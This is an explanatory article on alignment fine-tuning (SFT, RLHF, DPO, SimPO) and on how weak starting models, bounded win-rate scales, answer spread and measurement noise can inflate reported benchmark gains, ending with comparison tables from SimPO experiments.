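# How weak starting models inflate the reported gains of alignment fine-tuning methods

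## Starting models, fine-tuning methods and reported gains

In alignment fine-tuning, researchers take a language model that already produces fluent text and train it further so that its answers become more helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers who propose a new method usually apply it to an existing model and report the gain, which is the model's benchmark score after fine-tuning minus its score before.

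The gain reported for a fine-tuning method also depends on the model the researchers started with. If that model was poor because its earlier training was brief or used mediocre data, almost any sensible further training might improve it substantially. Readers may then credit the new method with an improvement that several older methods would also have produced. Understanding the evidence on how often this happens requires some knowledge of how developers train these models, which models and data academic papers tend to use, and what the benchmark scores compare.

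### From pretraining to preference optimization

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The resulting pretrained model contains a lot of knowledge but has not been trained to act as an assistant, so it may respond to a question with more questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, for one prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as

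$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Reducing the loss makes the example answers more probable. Bad answers never appear in the formula, and their probability falls only because all probabilities must sum to one. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that with two possible answers this indirect effect shrinks with the square of the bad answer's probability. SFT therefore soon has little effect on a bad answer that is already uncommon.

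The third stage works from comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person marks the better one. Researchers fit a reward model $r$, which assigns each answer a number, on the Bradley–Terry assumption that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability: zero becomes one half, and large positive numbers approach one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to maximize the objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

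$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average) over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers that the model generates. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could drift toward answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where the reward is no longer reliable. When another AI model supplies the comparisons, the procedure is called RLAIF. A newer branch, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR),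 replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

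The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranged, the equation expresses an answer's reward through the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, which is too expensive to compute, and leaves a loss that needs only a fixed set of preference pairs:

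$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the winning answer and $y_l$ the losing one. For each answer, $h$ is the logarithm of the ratio just described, so it is positive when the tuned model assigns the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. The loss falls when training raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the loser's. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly carry more weight. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two values of $h$, it can fall even when the winner becomes less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor. DPO starts training from the starting model's weights and uses that model's probabilities as the reference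 $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout.

SimPO, the best known of DPO's many successors in the academic literature on chat models, removes the yardstick. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had noticed that DPO's implicit reward often disagrees with the probabilities that govern what a model actually writes. Their loss uses those probabilities directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

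Dividing by $|y|$, the number of tokens in an answer, gives a per-token average, so long answers gain no advantage from length alone. The margin $\gamma$ is the lead the winner should have over the loser, and $\beta$ is now only a scaling factor. The method uses no reference model, but training still starts from an SFT checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights), and a small learning rate keeps the trained model fairly close to it.

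### The Zephyr recipe

Much of the academic work on these losses uses a recipe that Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face introduced in *Zephyr* (2023). They started with Mistral 7B, a pretrained model with seven billion weights that was very strong for its size at the time. For SFT they used UltraChat, the dialogue collection from *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023), which they describe as 1.47 million conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model trained on all of it capitalized words wrongly and, when asked about cleaning a car, began its answers by saying it had no personal experiences. So they corrected the data and filtered it down to about 200,000 conversations.

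The preference pairs came from the *UltraFeedback* (2023) dataset, which has 64,000 prompts with four answers each, written by various models and scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the loser. So the model that wrote the SFT answers was weaker than the one that judged the preference data.

SFT was a necessary step before DPO. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to the pretrained model, it scored 4.76 out of 10 on the MT-Bench chat test, compared with 7.00 when SFT came first. The model without SFT had trouble with the dialogue format and filled its answers with the markers that separate speakers' turns.

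The recipe spread for practical reasons. It needed no human annotators, a training run took two to four hours on 16 data-center GPUs, and the team released its code and data. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned models had only been through SFT. Working data and settings for DPO emerged around that autumn, and Zephyr was among the first models to use them. Meng and colleagues later adopted the pipeline for half of their experiments, added Llama-3-8B as a second pretrained model, and encouraged other researchers to use the same settings to make comparisons fairer. They valued the pipeline's transparency because anyone can inspect the data behind the starting model.

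For the other half they used an "Instruct" setup, which starts from chat models released by Meta and Mistral. These models have had much more extensive post-training, not all of which the companies disclosed. The preference pairs in this setup are nearly on-policy because the starting model generated the answers, which a separate reward model then ranked.

Two years later, the recipe is still in use. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, reused both of SimPO's setups. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B after UltraChat SFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this kind of training and testing standard. In October 2026, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, applied the recipe to Llama-3-8B and the newer Qwen3-8B-Base, and each preference run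 took less than two hours on four processors. *Ultra-DPO* (2026), from November, again pairs UltraChat SFT with UltraFeedback. Using the same recipe makes papers easier to compare, at least on the surface, but it also means that a weakness in the UltraChat starting models could affect a whole literature at once.

### What the chat benchmarks compare

The three most common tests in these papers all use a strong language model as judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) supported this practice by finding that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other.

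| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Answers by GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | Answers by an older GPT-4 (GPT-4-0314) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

On AlpacaEval 2, a win rate of 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo. The judge is biased toward long answers, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected with a regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They predict the judge's choices from the model that wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the opponent's. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be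 verbose instead of concise raised its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers from 22.9% to 64.3%, but raised its length-controlled rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

On their leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo has a length-controlled win rate of 19.3%, and Alpaca 7B, an early, hobbyist-scale open chat model from Stanford, has 5.9%. Llama-3-8B after UltraChat SFT, the starting model in one of Meng and colleagues' setups, scored 6.2%. By this measure, a common starting point for research on new alignment methods is about as good as Alpaca 7B.

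Arena-Hard has harder and more technical prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected them from 200,000 user queries to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, by filtering for qualities such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. The judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and grades its preference on a five-point scale. In a comparison of 20 leading models, Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 83.2% for AlpacaEval 2 and only 22.6% for MT-Bench. Small differences in MT-Bench scores are therefore not very reliable.

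Papers usually compare the starting model and the tuned model separately against the same strong opponent, and the gain is the difference between their win rates. Some papers also compare the tuned model directly against its starting model, as *Ultra-DPO* does with GPT-5.2 as judge. A weak starting model then affects the score more directly, because it is the opponent.

### Two meanings of "base model"

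The phrase "base model" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. It can mean the pretrained model, as it does for Pang and colleagues, whose base models are Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B, although preference optimization starts from versions of these that have already been through SFT. It can also mean whatever checkpoint a method starts from. Rafailov and colleagues come close to this sense when they call the SFT model the "base reference policy". Meng and colleagues' "Base" setup is easy to misread because it is named after the pretrained model, but its preference methods start from an SFT checkpoint. The terms "pretrained model" and "starting model" avoid the ambiguity.

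A starting model can score low because the pretrained model was weak or because its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was poor. The low score can also be a measurement error, in which case the model may be perfectly good. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Meta's own chat version of Llama-3-8B scored 26.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, roughly 20 points above the version fine-tuned on UltraChat. Both descend from the same pretrained model, so the gap must come from what happened after pretraining. How much of it is due to SFT is unclear, because Meta's version may also have been through RLHF.

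### Three separate claims

Critics who say a weak baseline makes a method look better than it is may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The claim that weak starting models inflate reported gains may mean that the same method improves a weaker model more than a stronger one. This is not self-evident. In Meng and colleagues' Llama-3 experiments, the stronger starting model gained slightly more, although it also trained on different preference pairs. A fair test changes only the starting model and keeps the method and its data fixed.

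The claim matters most to someone deciding whether to use a method. Xu and colleagues observe that practitioners choose among alignment methods largely by trial and error, and that a method which excels at one model size or task can collapse on another. Suppose a developer has a well-trained chat model without faults such as clumsy formatting or thin answers. If a method's published gain came mostly from repairing those faults, the developer can learn very little from it about what the method would add to their model. The UltraChat paper made a similar point about chat models in general, that "the journey from 0 to 60 is easy" and the rest is far harder.

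A weak starting model changes the ranking of methods only if it inflates some methods' gains more than others'. If it adds five points to every method's gain, all the gains are too large but the ranking stays the same. Uneven inflation could plausibly occur between DPO and SimPO. DPO penalizes departure from the reference model and SimPO does not, and Meng and colleagues suspected that keeping a model close to a weak reference may not help it. Letting the model move further from the reference improved results with their UltraChat version of Mistral 7B, whereas keeping it close worked better in some settings with stronger starting models, such as Llama-3-Instruct. Rankings can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the starting model, especially when authors tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

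Papers report improvements over the starting model and over a comparison baseline side by side, so the two claims are easy to confuse. The improvements can differ widely, as Tunstall and colleagues' results on the original AlpacaEval show. That version used an older and much weaker opponent. One epoch (a single pass through the data) of DPO raised their SFT model's score from 85.65% to 86.07%, which is well within the margin of error. Their comparison baseline, an extra epoch of SFT on the winning UltraFeedback answers, scored only 78.54%, more than seven points below the DPO model.

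The third claim is that the starting score itself was wrong, regardless of the model's quality. Sometimes the cause is a copying error. In Li, Xia and colleagues' results, the scores of the two UltraChat starting models are swapped relative to Meng and colleagues' table, which adds 2.2 points to every length-controlled gain on Mistral 7B and subtracts the same amount from every gain on Llama-3-8B. Separate evaluations also produce different scores. For Llama-3-8B after UltraChat SFT, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score is 6.2% in Meng and colleagues' paper, 6.8% in Qu and colleagues' and 3.7% in Pang and colleagues'. Some of that spread may come from retraining the model or from changes in the evaluation setup.

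Scores are also hard to compare across papers when companies withdraw the models used as judges and researchers have to substitute others. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) labels which of its scores come from GPT-4 and which from an open Llama model, because only the GPT-4 scores are comparable with SimPO's. OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version behind the older Arena-Hard results, so Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rejudge the Llama-3-8B checkpoints that Meng and colleagues had released. Under the new judge, every preference-optimized model scored below the SFT model it started from, and SimPO's 20-point gain became a six-point loss.

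Nearly all of that reversal comes from the starting SFT model's score, which rose from 3.3% with the old judge to 26.4% with the new one, GPT-4.1. The SimPO model's score fell from 23.4% to 20.1%, and the DPO model's barely changed, from 15.9% to 16.3%. GPT-4.1 may rate different kinds of answers highly, or one of the two evaluations may have mishandled the SFT model's answers. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results.

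## Why a weak starting model can produce a large gain

Most low starting scores reflect a real weakness rather than a measurement error, and that weakness can affect the gain in several ways. The model may lack simple things that almost any further training supplies. It may score in a range where the same improvement adds more points, or fewer. Its answers may vary so much in quality that training has plenty of good ones to reinforce. These mechanisms all bear on headroom, the amount of improvement that the benchmark, the training signal and the starting model allow. A weak model doesn't always have more headroom, and two of these mechanisms can make its gain smaller.

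### Missing basics

A model can answer a question correctly and still lose nearly every comparison because it rambles on after the answer, repeats itself or ignores the expected format. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such faults can lower a model's win rate. The pretrained model Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons against a copy trained with SFT on 1,030 examples. Adjusting the pretrained model's next-token probabilities with three hand-written rules, without changing its weights, raised the win rate to 24.4%. One rule made an ending more likely as the answer grew longer, another penalized tokens the model had already used, and the third shifted the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. Without the ending rule, the win rate was 10.4%.

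None of the rules contains information about what an instruction requires. Training on unsuitable data worked about as well. A version trained only to write poems won 22.9% of comparisons, and one trained on answers without their instructions won 43.3% (50% would be parity). But a version trained on chess games won only 2.1% and answered almost everything with chess moves.

These simple fixes work because the pretrained model already contains most of what it needs. Hewitt and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer 80.4% of the time before SFT and 77.4% after. Lin and colleagues reported in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) that pretrained models and their aligned versions rank the possible next tokens almost identically at most positions.

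According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly brings it out. Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the dispute more precise by asking how short a program can be and still bring a given model to a given score. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. A short program can therefore supply the basics, but the basics don't account for everything that separates a weak chat model from a strong one.

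The gain of method $m$ on starting model $S$ can be written as

$$G_m(S) = C(S) + U_m(S)$$

The common gain $C(S)$ is the gain that a simple control, such as a better prompt or a little more SFT, produces on the same model. The method-specific gain $U_m(S)$ is the rest of the method's gain.

Suppose a weak model scores 8% and the control raises it to 18%. Method A reaches 24% and method B reaches 21%, so their gains are 16 and 13 points, and the control accounts for 10 points of each. A stronger model starts at 30%, and the control adds nothing. If each method still adds the same number of points beyond the control, A gains 6 points and B gains 3. A's gain is more than twice as large on the weak model, but its lead over B is three points on both models. The methods also look more alike on the weak model, where B's gain is 81% of A's, than on the strong one, where it is half.

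Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect different methods to share a large part of their gains. They argue that for format, style and much of instruction following, the model can already produce the desired behavior reliably. SFT and preference methods that favor the same behavior then mainly stabilize it, although they may differ in how much data they need.

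The common part still needs checking for each method. For example, Tunstall and colleagues' model struggled with the dialogue format after DPO without prior SFT. Hewitt and colleagues' 22 points are also probably more than missing basics could account for in a typical paper, because their model had no SFT, whereas a model fine-tuned on UltraChat has at least learned to take turns.

### Bounded scores

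Win rates can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. The Bradley–Terry model offers a scale without that problem. Give the tested model a strength $a$ and the benchmark's opponent a strength $o$. The tested model's win rate is then $p = \sigma(a - o)$, and inverting the logistic function gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - o$$

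The left side is the log-odds of winning. It is zero at a win rate of 50% and has no upper or lower limit. The opponent stays the same before and after training, so an increase of 0.8 in the model's strength adds 0.8 to its log-odds wherever it started. Equivalently, it multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.2. In points, the result depends heavily on the starting score:

| Win rate before | Log-odds before and after | Win rate after | Gain in points | Share of losses removed |
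|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −2.75, −1.95 | 12.4% | 6.4 | 7% |
| 25% | −1.10, −0.30 | 42.6% | 17.6 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.00, 0.80 | 69.0% | 19.0 | 38% |
| 85% | 1.73, 2.53 | 92.7% | 7.7 | 51% |

The model at 85% gains few points because it is close to the ceiling, which is often what people mean when they say that strong models have less headroom. But most of the academic models tested on AlpacaEval 2 start well below 50%, where the floor matters more than the ceiling. A model at 6% gains about a third as many points as a model at 25% from the same improvement. In this range, percentage points understate how much a method improved a weak model, so the bounded scale can't explain why weak models would gain more.

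Equal gains in percentage points can mislead because they can correspond to different gains in log-odds. Going from 10% to 30% raises the log-odds by 1.35, while going from 30% to 50% raises them by only 0.85.

The last column of the table gives a third measure, the share of remaining errors removed, and by that measure the strongest model improved most. Some researchers treat this share as constant across starting levels. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* defends a model of recovery in which patients regain a roughly fixed share of the distance between their first score and the maximum. If a fine-tuning method similarly removed 20% of losses at every starting level, a model at 6% would gain 19 points and a model at 85% would gain three. Whether a method "works better" on weak models can therefore depend on the scale, and only results from several starting levels can show which scale fits.

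The log-odds calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to win on every prompt, but real benchmarks mix easy and hard prompts. Suppose a model wins 5% of the time on half the prompts and 95% on the other half, for an average of 50%. Adding 0.8 to the log-odds on every prompt raises the average to only 54.1%, a gain of about four points instead of the 19 it would gain if it won 50% of the time on every prompt.

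### The spread of a model's answers

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning make good answers more probable and bad ones less probable. A prompt provides little training signal if the starting model's answers to it are all of similar quality, whether good or bad.

A short derivation shows how much this matters. Take a single prompt, and assume that the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. As in the derivation of DPO, the KL-regularized optimum scales each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The density of rewards under the tuned model is therefore proportional to

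$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{r}{\beta}\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\big(r-\mu-s^2/\beta\big)^2}{2s^2}\Big)$$

The second form follows from completing the square. It is the same bell curve moved to the right, so the mean reward rises by

$$\Delta = \frac{s^2}{\beta}$$

For two normal distributions with equal spread, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by $2s^2$, which here is $s^2/(2\beta^2)$. It equals the divergence between the two models, because tuning changes an answer's probability only through its reward. Solving for $\beta$ and substituting gives

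$$\Delta = s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The gain does not depend on the mean $\mu$, so a model with poor answers on average gains no more than a model with good ones if the spread $s$ is the same. With $\beta = 1$, a model with $s = 1$ gains 1.0 in reward, while one with half that spread gains a quarter as much, 0.25. If both models instead move the same KL distance from their starting points, the one with half the spread gains half as much.

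How much a weak model can gain depends on how much the quality of its answers to the same prompt varies. A model that writes a good answer on some attempts and a broken one on others has a lot to gain, while one that always writes the same thin paragraph gains little, however low its average quality. Differences between prompts, such as doing well on cooking questions and badly on coding ones, don't count as this kind of variation.

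The derivation assumes normal rewards, training that reaches the exact optimum, and a benchmark that measures the same reward the training used. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of normal rewards. It proves that the optimal gain is always $\beta$ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the starting model and the tuned model, one in each direction. It also shows how to estimate this gain before any training, by sampling answers from the starting model and scoring them. About a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough.

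Their experiments count against the second assumption. On a summarization task and on a safety task that used Zephyr-7B as the starting model, DPO and the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO fell well below the theoretical limit. Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit but needed up to nearly 10,000 samples per prompt. The spread therefore determines how much a method could gain, but actual methods may gain much less.

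*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proved that no tuning algorithm can raise the average reward by more than $s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if the starting model's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Here $s$ describes the tails and can be larger than the standard deviation. With heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence, which allows larger gains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that, in practice, the reward used in training also eventually grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$.

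Heavy tails matter because a weak model may occasionally produce excellent answers. Suppose good answers earn 4 more units of reward than bad ones, with no answers in between, and $\beta = 1$. The KL-regularized optimum then adds 4 to the log-odds of a good answer, as a formula in Li and Liu's paper implies. A model that writes good answers 2% of the time reaches 53%, a gain of 51 percentage points, while one that starts at 60% reaches 99%, a gain of 39. The weaker model's reward rises by about 2.0, whereas the formula for normally distributed rewards would predict about 0.3. But a model that writes a good answer only once in 10,000 attempts reaches just 0.5%, so in this example a weak model gains a lot only if its good answers are rare but not extremely rare.

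Some methods also learn slowly when the spread of rewards is narrow. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied policy-gradient methods, which sample answers from the model and reinforce those that earn high rewards. It proved that the training signal from a prompt nearly vanishes when the standard deviation of its rewards is small, even if the average reward is far from the best possible. Three of the paper's seven text-generation datasets contained many such prompts.

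SFT learns from written examples, so it doesn't have this problem. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after SFT on as little as 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. A slightly better starting model can therefore gain far more from reinforcement learning than a very weak one.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the spread also depends on the reward model. The same reward model can separate one language model's answers clearly and give another's nearly identical scores. The paper's lower bound on the training time needed for a fixed improvement is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the bound ten times larger. Researchers who change the starting model but keep the reward model may therefore also change the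 effective training signal.

### Noise in the starting score

Gains can look larger for weak models even when the method improves every model equally. If a starting model's measured score is too low by chance, the measured gain is too high by the same amount.

Suppose two groups evaluate the same starting model, whose true win rate is 20%. One measures 17% and the other 23%, and both correctly measure the tuned model at 30%. The group with the lower starting score reports a gain of 13 points and the other reports 7, although the true gain is 10 points in both cases.

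*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reviews the statistics of this problem, which is well known in medicine. In many trials of blood-pressure drugs, patients with the highest initial readings improved most, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent for them. The association disappeared under a more suitable analysis. It was partly due to regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

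In the extreme case the starting score $x$ and the final score $y$ are unrelated and have the same variance $v$. The covariance between the gain $y - x$ and the start $x$ is then $-v$, and the gain has variance $2v$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{-v}{\sqrt{v \cdot 2v}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

If starting and final scores were unrelated, a plot of gains against starting scores would still show a strong downward trend, because the gain is the final score minus the starting score. The trend is weaker when the two scores are positively correlated, as they normally are. With equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between starting score and gain is about −0.32.

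In 1962 Oldham proposed correlating the gain with the average of the starting and final scores instead of with the starting score. The covariance is then half the difference between the variance of the final scores and that of the starting scores. It is zero when the variances are equal, so noise of equal size in both sets of scores no longer creates a trend. If weak models truly gain more, the final scores should lie closer together than the starting scores. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends examining the ratio of the two variances for this reason.

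Chiolero and colleagues point out that Oldham's method estimates how the gain relates to the level halfway between the starting and final scores, which isn't quite the same as how it relates to the starting level. The method also goes wrong when individuals differ a lot in how much they truly change, because those differences spread out the final scores. With win rates, the result also depends on the scale. In the example with a constant improvement of 0.8 log-odds, models at 6% and 25% rise to 12.4% and 42.6%, so the gap between them grows from 19 to 30 points. Oldham's method would suggest that strong models gain more when applied to percentages, but would find no difference on log-odds.

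If researchers know how noisy the scores are, they can use a correction by Blomqvist. Let $k$ be the share of the variance in starting scores that is due to noise, and $b$ the slope of a line fitted to gains against starting scores. The corrected slope is

$$b_{\text{true}} = \frac{b + k}{1 - k}$$

If a quarter of the variance is noise and the fitted slope is −0.25, the corrected slope is zero, and the apparent advantage of weak models was an artifact. If the fitted slope is −0.55, the corrected slope is −0.4, and a real effect remains. In Chiolero and colleagues' simulations, the correction gave the right answer on average, as long as the noise estimate was accurate. Estimating the noise for language models would mean evaluating the same checkpoint several times, and ideally repeating the SFT run too.

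The effect is probably modest for most published gains. With 805 prompts and a true win rate of 20%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points from sampling alone. Some of this error cancels because the starting and tuned models answer the same prompts. A team that trained five equally good SFT checkpoints and started from the lowest scorer would add about 1.6 points to its expected gain. Differences between labs can be larger. Published scores for Llama-3-8B after UltraChat SFT, for example, span three points. Noise on that scale could explain a gain of similar size, but not a 20-point gain.

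### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Models that should gain the most points | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing basics | Those with faulty format, length or endings, under nearly every method | Apply a cheap control first and see how much of the gain is left |
| Bounded scores | Those starting somewhat below 50% | Convert scores to log-odds and see whether the gains become equal |
| Spread of answers | Those whose answers to the same prompt differ most in reward, whatever their average | Sample and score several answers per prompt before training |
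| Noise | Those whose starting score came out low by chance | Evaluate the starting model again and see whether the extra gain disappears |

The mechanisms also differ in whether they can change the ranking of methods. Converting win rates to log-odds never reverses the order of two scores on the same benchmark. A mistaken starting score doesn't change the ranking if all the methods share it, and missing basics don't change it if every method supplies them. A narrow spread can change the ranking because it slows policy-gradient methods and leaves SFT largely unaffected.

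Missing basic skills and a wide spread in reward are hard to separate as causes of a large gain when the same fault produces both. A model that ends its answers cleanly only half the time lacks a basic skill, so its answers differ widely in reward. A preference method could improve such a model a lot just by favoring clean endings. Researchers could test for this by fixing the endings with a simple rule, measuring the spread again, and then running the preference method on the repaired model.

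## Results from single papers that tried weak and strong starting models

The simplest way to test these mechanisms is to run one method on both a weak and a strong starting model in the same paper. The same team scores both with the same judge and code, so differences between labs can't distort the comparison. But the models usually differ in several ways, and researchers often change the preference data and training settings along with the model. Paired results can therefore show whether a gain carries over to a better model, but not whether the quality of the starting model caused a difference.

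### SimPO on five starting models

Meng and colleagues ran DPO and SimPO on the UltraChat and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3-8B, and later on Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model from Google. The table gives win rates in percent (length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2). The last column gives SimPO's gain in log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Start | DPO | SimPO | SimPO gain, points | SimPO gain, log-odds |
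|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral 7B, UltraChat SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 13.1 | 1.09 |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 15.0 | 0.83 |
| | Llama-3-8B, UltraChat SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.8 | 1.45 |
| | Llama-3-8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 18.7 | 0.83 |
| | Gemma-2-9B-it | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 | 21.3 | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, UltraChat SFT | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 15.3 | 2.72 |
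| | Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 8.4 | 0.61 |
| | Llama-3-8B, UltraChat SFT | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 2.19 |
| | Llama-3-8B Instruct | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 11.5 | 0.58 |
| | Gemma-2-9B-it | 40.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 | 18.3 | 0.74 |

On AlpacaEval 2, both Instruct models gained slightly more points than their weaker UltraChat counterparts, and Gemma, which started highest, gained the most. In log-odds, the UltraChat model in each pair gained more, because it started near the bottom of the scale.

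The Instruct models' advantages of 1.9 and 2.9 points could be due to chance. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points for these models' AlpacaEval 2 win rates. If the length-controlled rates are about as noisy and the evaluations are independent, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 2.4 points for each pretrained model. In log-odds, the UltraChat model's advantage is about 1.4 standard errors for Mistral but nearly four for Llama-3.

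On Arena-Hard, however, the UltraChat models gained almost twice as many points as the Instruct models, a gap far too large to be sampling noise. Even if every score were at the least favorable end of its 95% confidence interval, Mistral's log-odds gain would be about 2.3 from the UltraChat start and less than 0.9 from the Instruct start. The UltraChat models also gained more on MT-Bench. With GPT-4 as judge, SimPO raised their scores by 1.0 and 1.1 points out of 10, while one Instruct model rose by 0.1 and the other fell by 0.1.

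Answer length may be one reason. The UltraChat models wrote short answers, and SimPO made them much longer. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, their answers grew by 34% for Mistral and 61% for Llama-3, while Mistral Instruct's grew by only 11% and Llama-3 Instruct's became 15% shorter. Thin answers are a simple fault that many forms of further training could fix. But length can't be the full explanation, because AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate also rewards long answers, and Mistral still gained more points on it from the Instruct start (20.1 against 14.6).

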